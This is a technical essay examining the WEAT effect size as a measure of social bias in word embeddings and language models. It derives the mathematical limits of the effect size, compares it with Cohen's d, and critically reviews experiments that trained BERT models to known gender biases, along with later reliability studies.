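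They use this result to show that d is magnitude-comparable. A bias score has this property if, for a fixed number of target words, its highest and lowest possible values do not depend on the attribute vectors. As long as g is not zero, d is 2 when all the X words are at one point with a positive score and all the Y words are at the opposite point. The word score s(w) is not magnitude-comparable, because its limits, ‖g‖ and −‖g‖, depend on the attribute vectors.

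Schröder and colleagues say that embeddings can be compared only if their scores have the same limits, but meeting that condition is not enough. Two embeddings that both have d = 1.5 can differ in bias, just as two correlations of 0.75 can describe lines with very different slopes.

The limit of 2 also depends on the sets being equal in size. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023), a study of WEAT across languages, changes the test statistic to allow for sets of different sizes. If X contains a fraction p of the target words and the denominator is still the standard deviation of all the word scores, the limit becomes 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 1/2 and 2.31 when p is 1/4.

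The choice of standard deviation also affects d. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) specifies the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of words. With m words in each set, d is √((2m − 1)/2m) times its value under the population standard deviation. The maximum falls from 2 to 1.41 for one word per set, 1.73 for two, 1.94 for eight and 1.98 for 25. The definition of magnitude-comparable still holds because it fixes the number of words, but the maximum d for a short list can be below the maximum for a longer one.

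### One word in each set

If X and Y contain one word each, W is zero because a single score cannot vary. The effect size is then 2 or −2 whenever the two scores differ at all. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) prove this and give examples in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*. With "woman" and "man" as the attribute words, the scores of "door" and "curtain" differ by 0.071, and d is 2. With "womanly" and "manly", the scores of "dog" and "cat" differ by only 0.001, and d is still 2.

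They count this among the flaws that make WEAT overestimate associations, and for one-word sets they are clearly right. They also describe some of these results as highly significant, because the published formula gives p = 0. But there are only two ways to assign two words to X and Y, so p is at least 1/2 when the observed assignment is counted, and the permutation test then correctly gives no evidence of an association.

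Every set in the ten tests of 2017 had at least six words, so the tests do not have this problem in its pure form, but a list of near-synonyms can come close. If the vectors of eight target words are almost identical, their scores are too, and the set behaves much like a single word.

### Does the gap matter?

In 2021, Schröder and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from their proof. They wrote that the magnitude of d depends on the variance inside the groups but not on the difference between the groups. *The SAME score* (2022), the revised version of their paper, repeats the statement. The formula for d shows that it is wrong except when W = 0. For any fixed W above zero, d rises with the gap, at a rate of

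W / (W + Δ²/4)^(3/2)

This is always positive. The table shows what happens when the gap and the spread change.

| Scores in X | Scores in Y | Gap | Standard deviation within each group | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20, 0.00 | 0.00, −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.41 |
| 0.30, 0.10 | −0.10, −0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.79 |
| 0.50, 0.30 | −0.30, −0.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.94 |
| 0.60, −0.20 | 0.20, −0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
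| 0.20, 0.20 | −0.20, −0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.0011, 0.0009 | −0.0009, −0.0011 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 1.99 |

In the top three rows, the spread is constant and d rises with the gap, but more slowly as d approaches 2. Across the three rows with a gap of 0.40, d ranges from 0.89 to 2.00. The gap in the last row is only 1/200 as large, but d is 1.99 because the gap is 20 times the standard deviation within each group.

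The accurate claim is that only the ratio of the gap to the within-group spread counts. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the formula by √W makes this explicit:

d = R / √(1 + R²/4), where R = Δ/√W

The 2024 paper corrects the earlier statement by noting that changing the variance of the word scores can change d without changing whether the groups are separable.

A debiasing method that changed the scores 0.30, 0.10, −0.10 and −0.30 to those in the fourth row would halve d by spreading out the scores within each group, although the groups would still differ by 0.40 on average. A method that changed them to those in the last row would remove almost all of the difference between the words but raise d from 1.79 to 1.99, so someone who judged both methods by d alone would prefer the first.

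Dividing by a measure of spread makes a gap in cosine similarity easier to interpret, since cosines have no natural unit and the length of g differs between models. A raw gap of 0.05 is small if word scores across the embedding typically vary by 0.2, but large if they vary by 0.01. However, WEAT measures spread only among the target words. The analyst picks these words, often because they are good examples of a category, and a more uniform list gives a larger d for the same gap. The 2017 results table lists effect sizes and p-values but no gaps, so a reader can't tell whether the d of 1.81 for names comes from a wide gap or a narrow spread.

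The permutation test avoids this difficulty because it compares regroupings of the same words. The overall standard deviation is the same for every regrouping, so ranking them by d gives the same order as ranking them by gap. The spread does affect comparisons of d between different word lists or embeddings.

### Comparison with Cohen's d

Because Cohen's d divides by the within-group spread, it is the ratio R above, apart from a small-sample correction. WEAT's effect size is often given the same name, for instance in *Global Voices, Local Biases*, which calls it "Cohen's effect size d". The formula converts one into the other:

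| Cohen's d | WEAT's d |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 1.96 |

The WEAT effect size and Cohen's d are nearly equal for weak effects but far apart for strong ones, because Cohen's d has no upper limit. The 2017 effect sizes of 1.06 and 1.81 convert to Cohen's d values of 1.25 and 4.25, if Caliskan and colleagues divided by the number of words when calculating the standard deviation. The higher figure is 1.7 times the lower one on WEAT's scale and 3.4 times on Cohen's. Averaging or subtracting WEAT effect sizes near the top of the range therefore understates differences in R.

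The thresholds for small, medium and large effects (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) hardly change when converted. But Caliskan-Islam and colleagues attach these labels to the human IAT results, where the spread has a different meaning. In an experiment with people, it measures variation among participants, which other researchers can estimate by recruiting more of them. In WEAT, it measures variation among the listed words, so replacing a varied list of occupations with a uniform one can turn a "medium" effect into a "large" one without any change to the embedding. Chance also changes d considerably when the lists are short.

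A "large" effect size can reasonably mean that the gap between the two groups is large compared with the variation among these particular words. The embedding may still associate the words only weakly with the attributes, and the association may do little harm.

### Low scores for groups that do not overlap

Even when every word in X scores above every word in Y, d need not be high. For two bell-shaped distributions, a Cohen's d of 0.8 means that a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other about 71 per cent of the time, so complete separation would need a much larger effect. But the scores in short word lists need not be bell-shaped, and a single extreme word can increase the spread enough to pull d down sharply.

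Suppose X has one word at 0.40 and seven at 0.01, and all eight words in Y are at −0.01, so the groups do not overlap. The mean of X is about 0.059 and the gap between the means is 0.069, but the extreme word raises the overall standard deviation to 0.097. This gives d = 0.71, below the usual threshold for a large effect. If the extreme word moves from 0.40 to 0.01, the gap shrinks to 0.02, but the variation inside X disappears and d rises to 2. If these words were occupations, a debiasing method that corrected the one strongly gendered word would nearly triple the effect size.

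There is a limit to how far d can fall in this way. With m words in each set and no overlap between the groups, d is always above

2 / √(2m − 1)

| Words in each set | Lower limit of d without overlap |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.36 |
| 25 | 0.29 |
| 32 | 0.25 |

To see why, rank the words from highest to lowest score. We can build any such ranking by starting with equal scores and adding steps, each of which raises the top k words by the same amount. The gap of the finished list is the sum of the gaps that the steps create. Its standard deviation is at most the sum of the steps' standard deviations. So d for the whole list can't be lower than the lowest d of any single step. A step that raises k of the m words in X, and no others, has

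d = 2√(k / (2m − k))

This is smallest when k = 1, which gives the limit above. Steps that raise all of X and part of Y give the same values in reverse order. Complete separation requires a step between X and Y, however small, and such a step has d = 2, so d stays above the limit. If one word is extreme enough, d can be arbitrarily close to the limit. With the sample standard deviation, the limit is √(2/m), or 1.00 for two words per set and 0.50 for eight.

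If d is positive but under the limit, the groups therefore overlap or at least touch. With eight words per set, the groups can be completely separated at a d of 0.7 but not at 0.4.

The effect size can also be high when the groups overlap. Suppose seven words in X score 0.10 and the eighth scores −0.11, while every word in Y scores −0.10. One X word lies below every Y word, but d is 1.74. The permutation test gives a smaller p-value for the fully separated list, even though its d is only 0.71. In that list, the original grouping produces a larger difference between the group means than any of the other 12,869 groupings, so p is about 0.00008, counting the original. In the overlapping list, eight other groupings produce a larger difference than the original, so p is about 0.0007.

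By "separated", Caliskan and colleagues must then mean that the group means are far apart relative to the spread, not that a line could be drawn between the groups. Schröder and colleagues later found the same mismatch in real vectors from the model DistilBERT, where a more clearly separated selection of job titles had a lower effect size.

### The occupation example of 2021

Schröder and colleagues (2021) introduce the problem with six occupations, three stereotypically male and three stereotypically female. They computed the word scores from BERT vectors, with male terms as A and female terms as B, and reported three effect sizes.

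| X | Y | Reported d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| footballer, bishop | hairdresser, sociologist | 1.7299 |
| footballer, bishop | hairdresser, nurse | −0.0865 |
| footballer, lawmaker | hairdresser, nurse | 0.000016 |

According to the paper, the second and third comparisons use occupations with more extreme word scores, so the result from a sound measure should have risen. *The SAME score* repeats the example with the same values.

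The reported values are inconsistent with this description. The first effect size is positive, so footballer and bishop have a higher mean score than hairdresser and sociologist. If nurse leans further towards the female terms than sociologist does, putting nurse in Y lowers the mean of Y and widens the gap. The spread can reduce d but can't change its sign, so d could not be −0.0865. For the gap to become negative, nurse would have to be closer to the male terms than sociologist is.

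The third value has a similar problem. An effect size of almost zero requires the two group means to be almost equal. But if lawmaker also leans further towards the male terms than bishop, the gap between the means should be wider than in either of the other comparisons. If both male occupations score above both female ones, d must be above 1.15 with the population standard deviation, or above 1.00 with the sample standard deviation. The paper may have used the sample standard deviation, since 1.7299 is just below 1.7321, the maximum for two words per set under that formula. With either formula, there must be an error in the reported values, the grouping or the description of the word scores.

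The effect the example was meant to illustrate does exist, but it is smaller. If X has scores of 0.10 and 0.08 and Y has scores of −0.08 and −0.10, the gap between their means is 0.18 and d = 1.99. Replacing the −0.08 with −0.40 widens the gap to 0.34 but lowers d to 1.70.

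## Experiments with deliberately trained biases and selected words

Algebra shows how d responds to a given list of word scores, but to test whether d follows the biases of a real model, researchers need models whose biases they already know. Schröder and colleagues built such models for their 2021 paper by training copies of BERT on sentences that tie each occupation to "he" or "she" with a chosen probability. They tried a different design in 2023, and in 2024 they compared selections of job titles on unaltered models.

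These models are old and small by current standards. Google released BERT in 2018, and the version used in the two training experiments has about 110 million parameters.

### Building 330 models with known biases

Schröder and colleagues took a published list of occupations and kept the 258 that are gender-neutral. They gave each occupation a probability of appearing with a male pronoun, so a nurse, for example, might be male in 60 per cent of sentences. They put each occupation into sentence templates, such as one about an employee enjoying "his" or "her" lunch, and picked the pronoun at random according to that probability. BERT learns by predicting hidden words. The researchers hid only the pronouns, so the model had to learn which gender went with which occupation. The paper reports 30 templates and 7,770 sentences, although 258 × 30 is 7,740 and the appendix lists 35 templates.

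The researchers drew the occupation probabilities from normal distributions. The mean ranged from 0.25 to 0.75 and the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.35, both in steps of 0.05, which gave 66 combinations. Changing the mean changes the skew, and changing the standard deviation changes how much the occupations differ. For each combination, the researchers fixed one set of probabilities and trained five models on newly generated sentences, 330 models in total.

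The actual biases must have differed somewhat from these settings. A normal distribution with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.35 puts about a quarter of its values below zero, and a probability cannot be negative. The random choice of pronouns also added noise. With 30 per cent of the sentences held back for validation, each occupation had about 21 training sentences, so its share of male pronouns could easily miss the target by ten percentage points. Neither problem matters much, because the main comparisons use what each model learned rather than the intended settings.

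To check what each model had learned, Schröder and colleagues wrote 20 new templates and recorded the probability that the model assigned to a male pronoun for each occupation. They kept a model for further analysis only if the R² between these probabilities and the pronoun shares in its training data was above 0.7. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other explains.) They do not report how many models failed.

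*Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples* (2023) describes a simpler way to train models to known bias levels, by varying the proportions of sentences with male and female words in the training data as a whole. This mainly changes the skew, so d could completely fail to track these bias levels and still be a good measure of differences between groups. The 66 combinations in the 2021 study separate skew from differences between groups.

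### SAME, the skew score and the stereotype score

The same paper introduced three scores to compete with d. All three start by dividing the word score by ‖g‖, the length of the attribute difference, which leaves only the cosine:

b(w) = s(w) / ‖g‖ = cos(w, g)

This normalised word score always lies between −1 and 1. SAME, short for "Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings", is the mean of its absolute values, and the skew and stereotype scores are its mean and standard deviation:

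SAME = mean of |b(w)|

skew score = mean of b(w)

stereotype score = standard deviation of b(w)

None of them requires a partition. The table applies them to two of the invented lists from earlier, assuming that ‖g‖ is 0.5. The last row has the same words as the second, only grouped differently.

| Scores in X | Scores in Y | d | SAME | Skew score | Stereotype score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
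| 0.06, 0.04 | −0.04, −0.06 | 1.96 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.26, 0.24 | 0.16, 0.14 | 1.96 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.26, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.16 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

SAME is zero only if every word score is zero, so unlike d, it is unbiased-trustworthy. But it has the same value for four words that all lean male by 0.10 as for two that lean male and two that lean female by that amount. Schröder and colleagues therefore recommend using the skew and stereotype scores together to see what kind of bias a list has.

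Their printed formula for the stereotype score mistakenly places the factor 1/|W|, where |W| is the number of words, outside the square root instead of inside it. As printed, the formula gives the standard deviation divided by √|W|, which for 258 occupations is about a sixteenth of the intended value. In the surrounding text and the proofs, the score is an ordinary standard deviation. The error would not affect correlations across models tested on the same words, but it would make longer lists look less biased.

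The experiment also included two older scores. Direct Bias is the mean absolute cosine between the words and a bias direction, which principal component analysis (PCA) extracts from pairs such as "he" and "she". Mean Average Cosine Similarity (MAC) averages the words' distances from all the attribute sets without contrasting one set with another.

### What the scores followed

Schröder and colleagues first compared the scores of individual occupations within each model, where WEAT and SAME must perform equally well because s(w) and b(w) differ only by a constant factor. The R² of WEAT and SAME with the trained biases varied widely from model to model but averaged about 0.4, compared with about 0.1 for the Direct Bias and about zero for MAC. Models passed the learning check only if their pronoun predictions reached 0.7, so the cosines captured much less of the bias than the predictions did.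 The researchers suggest that some models represent gender in a way that no single direction captures, which would limit every score computed from these cosines in the same way.

The poor result for the Direct Bias supports WEAT's practice of averaging the attribute vectors. The PCA direction was on average 10.9 degrees away from the averaged direction in models where the two methods did about equally well, and 17.6 degrees away where the Direct Bias did much worse.

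Schröder and colleagues next compared the measures using one overall score per model. They summarised each model's pronoun predictions in three ways: the mean probability of a male pronoun, the standard deviation of that probability across occupations, and the total distance of the probabilities from 0.5. Only the skew score was significantly related to the mean, with an R² of 0.21. WEAT, SAME and the stereotype score were all significantly related to the standard deviation, and the stereotype score clearly did best. It also did best on the total distance from 0.5, followed by SAME and then WEAT.

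As the theory predicts, d did not follow the mean, because a bias shared by all the words cancels out of d. The skew score's result is more surprising, since it was built to measure the mean but accounted for only about a fifth of the mean's variation. A possible explanation is that equal closeness to male and female terms does not correspond exactly to an even chance of "he" and "she". If that offset differs between models, it distorts the skew score and SAME, which both depend on where zero lies, but not the stereotype score. This would also explain why the stereotype score did better than SAME at the task SAME was designed for.

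The significance tests also call for some caution because the 330 models are not independent observations. They form 66 groups of five, and the models in each group share the same occupation probabilities. An R² of 0.21 would still be significant with 66 observations, but a much weaker relationship might not be.

### A partition unrelated to the training

The experiment divided the occupations in a way that put WEAT at a disadvantage. Schröder and colleagues assigned them to X and Y using ratings of how stereotypically male or female each is in society, but they had drawn the trained probabilities at random. A model might therefore have learned that nurses are usually men and carpenters usually women, while WEAT still compared stereotypically male occupations with stereotypically female ones.

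If the word scores are unrelated to the partition, d stays near zero however strong the biases are. With 258 words in two equal groups, d would by chance have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2/√257, or about 0.12. It would fall between −0.25 and 0.25 about 95 per cent of the time, whether the trained probabilities ran from 0.4 to 0.6 or from 0 to 1.

Yet d was significantly related to the spread of the biases. BERT's original training may explain this, because the new training may not have erased the stereotypes the model already had. Suppose these stereotypes leave a gap of 0.10 between X and Y, with a standard deviation of 0.05 inside each group, so that d = 1.41. Training on random probabilities then adds variation inside both groups. If the added variation has a standard deviation of 0.10 and is unrelated to the old scores, the within-group variance W rises from 0.0025 to 0.0125,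 and d falls to 0.82.

In that case, d would fall as the trained biases became more extreme. R² can't rule this out because, as a square, it can be equally high whether d rises or falls. The finding that WEAT "tracked" the spread is therefore weaker evidence for WEAT than it appears. The stereotype score's better performance is also little evidence of how well d measures a stereotype that matches its partition.

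The result for the mean does not have this weakness, since d ignores a lean that all the target words share, however the words are divided. The mismatch could also arise in practice, because an analyst who applies conventional stereotypes to an unfamiliar model doesn't know whether the model's biases follow them. The experiment shows what can happen when they do not.

Schröder and colleagues compared their own proposed scores with rival ones, using measures that suited their own. The mean, the standard deviation and the total distance from 0.5 correspond directly to the skew score, the stereotype score and SAME. The comparison did not include the counterpart of d, which would be the gap between X and Y in the model's pronoun predictions, divided by the standard deviation of those predictions.

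### Dropping half of the words

The researchers also tested how much each score depends on the choice of words. For every model, they computed the score on all 258 occupations and then on 100 random selections of half of them. They averaged the absolute changes and divided by the width of the score's possible range. The last column below shows the average before that division.

| Score | Reported change | Width of range | Change in the score's own units |
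| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WEAT's d | 0.0397 | 4 | 0.16 |
| Skew score | 0.0022 | 2 | 0.0044 |
| Stereotype score | 0.0016 | 1 | 0.0016 |
| SAME | 0.0016 | 1 | 0.0016 |

In the reported figures, WEAT changed about 25 times as much as SAME and 18 times as much as the skew score. Schröder and colleagues attribute this to the division into X and Y and conclude that WEAT is far less robust.

Much of the contrast comes from dividing by the theoretical range. Real word scores rarely come near 1 or −1, so a score such as SAME uses only a small part of its range and any change in it looks tiny. The effect size is measured in standard deviations of the word scores, so even small differences between words can produce large values on its scale from −2 to 2.

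Measuring both changes in standard deviations gives a fairer comparison. Dropping a random half of 258 words shifts the mean of the remaining scores by about 0.05 standard deviations on average. The skew score is such a mean, so this is its expected change. (Its observed change of 0.0044 implies that the normalised word scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.09.) The change in d was 0.16, about three times as large. Some of this difference is unavoidable because d compares two means, each based on about half the words. With equal groups, the gap between the means is expected to change by about 0.10 standard deviations.

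WEAT is thus less stable than the scores that treat all the words as one list, as Schröder and colleagues found, but by a factor closer to 3 than to 25. It is less stable because it measures the difference between two groups, which is noisier than a single average.

### The 2023 follow-up

*So Can We Use Intrinsic Bias Measures or Not?* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) changed the design in WEAT's favour. It used 100 occupations, 165 training templates and 113 test templates, and added religion and ethnicity to gender. Two settings, with four values each, controlled how unequal the groups could be, and the researchers again trained five copies of BERT on each of the 16 combinations. A model passed the learning check if its predictions had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the training data. If it failed, they trained it again from the original BERT, up to five times, and kept the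 best attempt.

The published procedure for gender randomly assigns each occupation a majority gender. The minority gender's share ranges from 2.5 to 47.5 per cent. Since about half of the occupations lean each way, the models should have strong stereotypes and little skew, which is the kind of bias WEAT can detect.

The partition also fits the training much better. The researchers took X and Y from the training data, after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to represent an analyst's imperfect knowledge. If the noise is independent for each gender, about one occupation in seven ends up in the wrong group.

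They tested WEAT in the form of the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which applies the same formulas to vectors of whole sentences containing the words. They measured the bias in the data and in the model's predictions as the distance from an equal split between the genders. The table gives the correlations for gender.

| Score | Correlation with bias in the training data | Correlation with bias in the model's predictions |
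| --- | --- | --- |
| SEAT | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Neighbour test | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Direct Bias | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Classification test | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Clustering test | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The neighbour test counts how many of a word's nearest neighbours belong to the same stereotyped group. The other two tests check whether a classifier or a clustering algorithm can recover the groups from the vectors. SEAT did better than these more elaborate methods. Its correlation with the training data was 0.64, the same as that of the model's own predictions.

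These numbers may not describe the effect size, however. Schröder and colleagues present two sets of correlations, one for the scores of single occupations and one for overall scores such as d. Every correlation that appears in both sets is identical to two decimal places, including all those for SEAT and the Direct Bias, yet they describe the overall correlations as slightly lower. The numbers for single occupations may have ended up in both figures. The safest reading is that word scores followed the trained biases fairly well, and that d may have too.

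SEAT's word scores were unstable across the five models trained on the same probabilities. Their average percentage difference was 1.358, against 0.358 for the Direct Bias and 0.291 for the models' predictions. The researchers explain that SEAT's scores were generally low, and percentage differences grow quickly when scores are close to zero. But they also report that the scores often changed sign, so the same occupation could lean male in one model and female in another. Because this test compares the scores of single words, it doesn't show whether d was unstable too. If all the scores in a model had shifted by the same amount, some signs would have flipped while d stayed the same.

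SEAT handles only two attribute sets, so the researchers used a generalised version of WEAT for religion and ethnicity. It had correlations of 0.29 and 0.23 with the training data, while the Direct Bias had a correlation of −0.10 for religion. The researchers suggest that these models may encode gender along a straight line but represent categories with more groups in a more complex way. *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2026) notes that earlier research suggests linear methods should be able to learn both gender and ethnicity. The poor results for religion and ethnicity might then come from the scores or the smaller number of templates rather than from the way the models represent these categories.

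### Selected job titles in DistilBERT and GPT

The 2024 experiment by Schröder and colleagues used two models as released by their developers: DistilBERT, a compressed 2019 version of BERT, and OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. The researchers computed word scores for stereotypically male and female job titles, using 25 attribute words per gender.

One experiment compared two selections of titles in DistilBERT. The word scores of the male and female titles were almost separable with the larger selection. They were clearly separated with the smaller one, so an observer would probably call the bias more obvious there, but the effect size d was lower.

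Removing titles from the region where two groups meet would normally raise d, because it widens the gap between the groups' means. For d to fall, the gap must have shrunk relative to the spread within the groups. This can happen if the selection also leaves out many titles close to their group's average, which makes the remaining titles more varied. The DistilBERT result confirms that the mismatch between separation and d can occur with real vectors and plausible words. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers compared only two selections, which they chose themselves.

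In GPT, by contrast, the male and female titles had similar distributions of word scores, and d was low. Schröder and colleagues conclude that a large difference in effect size can still reveal a real difference in bias, and they advise reporting the p-value with the effect size. They consider WEAT useful for confirming that a bias exists but not for measuring how strong it is. The three cases fit that conclusion, since d distinguished groups that were separable, or nearly so, from groups that overlapped heavily, but put the two DistilBERT selections in the wrong order.

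### Differences between the attribute vectors

Comparing raw word scores or gaps between models to avoid the problems of d has its own problem, because their size depends on ‖g‖. The table gives the 2024 paper's measurements of ‖g‖ and each model's release year.

| Model | Year | Reported length of g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DistilRoBERTa (base) | 2019 | 0.198 |
| RoBERTa (base) | 2019 | 0.235 |
| DistilBERT (base) | 2019 | 0.433 |
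| ELECTRA (base generator) | 2020 | 0.518 |
| BERT (base) | 2018 | 0.568 |
| GPT | 2018 | 0.728 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 0.842 |
| BERT (large) | 2018 | 1.123 |
| ALBERT (base) | 2019 | 1.123 |
| XLNet (base) | 2019 | 5.206 |

If these lengths were correct for vectors of length 1, a word whose vector had a cosine of 0.2 with g would have a word score of 0.04 in DistilRoBERTa and 0.22 in BERT (large). Its raw score would be more than five times as high in BERT (large), even though the word would be equally aligned with the male–female direction in both models.

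The figures are not reliable enough for such conversions. The value for XLNet is too high for vectors of length 1, so the researchers probably kept the vectors at their original lengths. If they did so for every model, part of the variation in the table comes from vector length, which does not affect cosines. The identical values for BERT (large) and ALBERT may be a coincidence or a copying error.

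The 330 models of 2021 give better evidence that ‖g‖ matters. The researchers compared the standard deviations of the word scores within each group of five models with the same occupation probabilities. These differed by 15.0 per cent on average for the raw scores s(w) and 12.1 per cent for the normalised scores b(w). The models' predictions differed by 9.6 per cent, so dividing by ‖g‖ removed about half of the excess over that figure. The arrangement of the attribute vectors therefore varied even between models in the same group, which had learned nearly the same biases.

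The largest model in the table has fewer than 400 million parameters. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applies WEAT to two more recent embedding models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. The targets are 20 "agentic" job postings in stereotypically masculine language and 20 "communal" ones in stereotypically feminine language. The effect sizes range from 1.01 to 1.45, so WEAT still easily detects the contrast between the groups. But nobody trained these models to hold known biases, so the result can't show how accurately d measures them.

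The paper also infers from the effect size that the communal postings are closer to the female terms than to the male ones. A positive d does not establish this, because both groups could be closer to the male terms. The paper also plots the word score of every posting, and these scores can show whether the inference is correct.

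## Repeated measurements with other words and other vector geometry

Nobody knows the true bias of most models, so researchers cannot check d against it. They can still measure the same model again with different words, contexts or vector processing and see how much d changes. They need to know how much d varies by chance to judge these changes.

### Effect sizes of random groupings

Suppose the word scores are fixed and an analyst picks the m words of X at random from the 2m target words. Let z be each score minus the overall mean, divided by the standard deviation. The z values add up to 0 and have a variance of 1. The effect size d is 2/m times the sum of z over X, as in the proof that d lies between −2 and 2.

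The average d over all groupings is zero, because swapping X and Y reverses its sign. To find the variance, note that each of the m words contributes a variance of 1 to the sum. The draws are not independent, however. Because all the z values add up to zero, a high value in one place leaves lower ones for the others, and any two draws have a covariance of −1/(2m − 1). X contains m(m − 1) ordered pairs of words, so

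variance of the sum = m − m(m − 1)/(2m − 1) = m²/(2m − 1)

Multiplying by (2/m)² gives a variance of 4/(2m − 1) for d, and therefore

standard deviation of d = 2/√(2m − 1)

If the values of d follow a bell curve, 5 per cent of them lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which is the approximate threshold for significance in a one-sided test.

| Words in each set | Standard deviation of d | 5% threshold | Random groupings with d above 0.5 |
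| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 20% |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 17% |
| 16 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 8% |
| 25 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 4% |
| 32 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 2% |

With eight words per set, about one random grouping in six gives a "medium" effect of 0.5 or more, and about one in three gives an effect of that size in either direction. Even a "large" effect of 0.8 falls just short of significance. With 25 words per set, an effect of 0.5 is significant. Ono and colleagues' published results fit these figures closely. They report d = 0.48 for BERT on the science and arts test, which has eight words per set (p = 0.17), and the same effect for RoBERTa on the test with 32 names per set (p = 0.03).

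The standard deviation in the table is exact, but the thresholds are approximate and can be wrong when one word has an extreme score. For example, the earlier list with one extreme word had a d of only 0.71 but a p-value of about 0.00008. The permutation test handles such lists correctly because it uses the actual scores.

### Contrived attribute words

The permutation test regroups the target words but keeps the attribute words fixed, so it can't show whether other attribute words would have given a different answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues put "door" in X and "curtain" in Y, then varied the attributes. "Door" leans 0.021 further towards the male word than "curtain" does when the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", but 0.071 further towards the female word when they are "man" and "woman".

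With one word per set, d is always 2 or −2, so only its sign is informative. Here the sign changes because the gap changes direction, which no other denominator would prevent. A third pair, "girlish" and "boyish", gives a gap of −0.042. The researchers call this inconclusive because the one-sided p-value is 0.5, but the negative sign means that "door" again leans further towards the male word.

Longer lists make this kind of manipulation harder, since one odd word affects an average less. But *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) reports that the scores of individual words depend heavily on the chosen gender pair, such as "she" and "he", and on whether the word is singular or plural.

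Word frequency is one reason why attribute words can give different results. In idealised versions of GloVe and word2vec (an older embedding method), the length of a word's vector depends on how common the word is. Ethayarajh and colleagues treat a target word w as unbiased if it has the same dot product with two attribute words a and b. Cosine similarity divides each dot product by the length of the attribute vector, so the two cosines differ if a and b are not equally common. Writing one cosine in terms of the other gives

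s(w) = cos(w, a) × (1 − ‖a‖/‖b‖)

The bracket has the same value for every target word. Multiplying by such a constant can change the sign of d but not its size, so d is the same size as an effect size calculated from cos(w, a) alone. If the words in X are more closely related than those in Y to both attribute words, d can be large even though every target word is unbiased by this definition. In a real embedding, other differences would hide the effect of a very slight mismatch in frequency. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider gender words fairly safe, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common, but see a greater risk with pleasant and unpleasant words.

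A researcher can also report how much a score depends on its word list. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) uses a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and recomputes the result, because WEAT-style measures are known to be sensitive to word choice. The paper's score is the mean word score of a single list, such as words about work, so unlike d, it detects skew.

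### The reliability of word scores

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, carried out a larger study of repeated measurements. They trained embeddings on posts from the Reddit forum AskScience, posts from the Reddit forum AskHistorians, and Wikipedia articles. For each of these collections, they trained 32 embeddings with GloVe and 32 with the skip-gram version of word2vec, 192 in total. The embeddings in each set of 32 differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training.

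They scored each target word with 23 gender pairs, such as "father" and "mother", and three scoring rules. The first rule is the WEAT word score with one attribute word on each side. The second, RIPA, projects the word's vector, without scaling it to length 1, onto the line between the two gender words. The third counts how many of the word's 100 nearest neighbours lean male and how many lean female.

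The results were fairly stable across seeds. Du and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 when repeated measurements agree and 0 when they are mostly noise. Most words and most gender pairs scored above 0.6. In the skip-gram embeddings of Wikipedia, 0.01 per cent of 10,000 common words fell below 0.5, compared with 0.1 per cent of the full vocabulary. Rarer words were less reliable, which matters for lists of unusual names or technical terms. The training algorithm explained 18 per cent of the variation in reliability between words, and the scoring rule only 0.4 per cent.

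The three scoring rules agreed much less well with one another. Their intraclass correlations were mostly low, although the ordinary correlations between them across target words ranged from 0.84 to 0.92. These results are compatible because an ordinary correlation ignores differences in scale, while this intraclass correlation falls if one rule gives more spread-out scores than another. For a single target word, the intraclass correlation also measures whether the rules agree on which gender pairs make that word look more male. The rules may therefore rank words similarly even when their intraclass correlations are low.

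Du and colleagues also measured the consistency of six of the eight-word lists from the 2017 tests, using Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how strongly the items in a list vary together. Most lists reached 0.7, the usual standard for acceptable consistency, but the results depended on the training text. The mathematics words were highly consistent in embeddings trained on AskScience but much less so in those trained on AskHistorians.

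A high alpha here means that the scores of the eight words rise and fall together when the gender pair changes, which is weaker support for d than it may seem. If "algebra" always scored 0.1 higher than "geometry", alpha would not fall, but the difference would add to the within-group spread and so affect d. If a change of gender pair raised the scores of all the words in X and Y equally, alpha would be high but d would not change. The study provides good evidence that word scores are repeatable across seeds but did not measure the repeatability of d. Noise that differs from word to word would tend to widen the spread within each group and pull d towards zero.

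### A distribution of effect sizes over contexts

Models such as BERT add another source of variation because they give a word a different vector in every sentence. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, designed the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) to measure this variation. They collected sentences containing each target and attribute word from 500 million Reddit comments and ran them through the model. They drew one vector at random for each word, calculated d, and repeated this 10,000 times to get a distribution of effect sizes.

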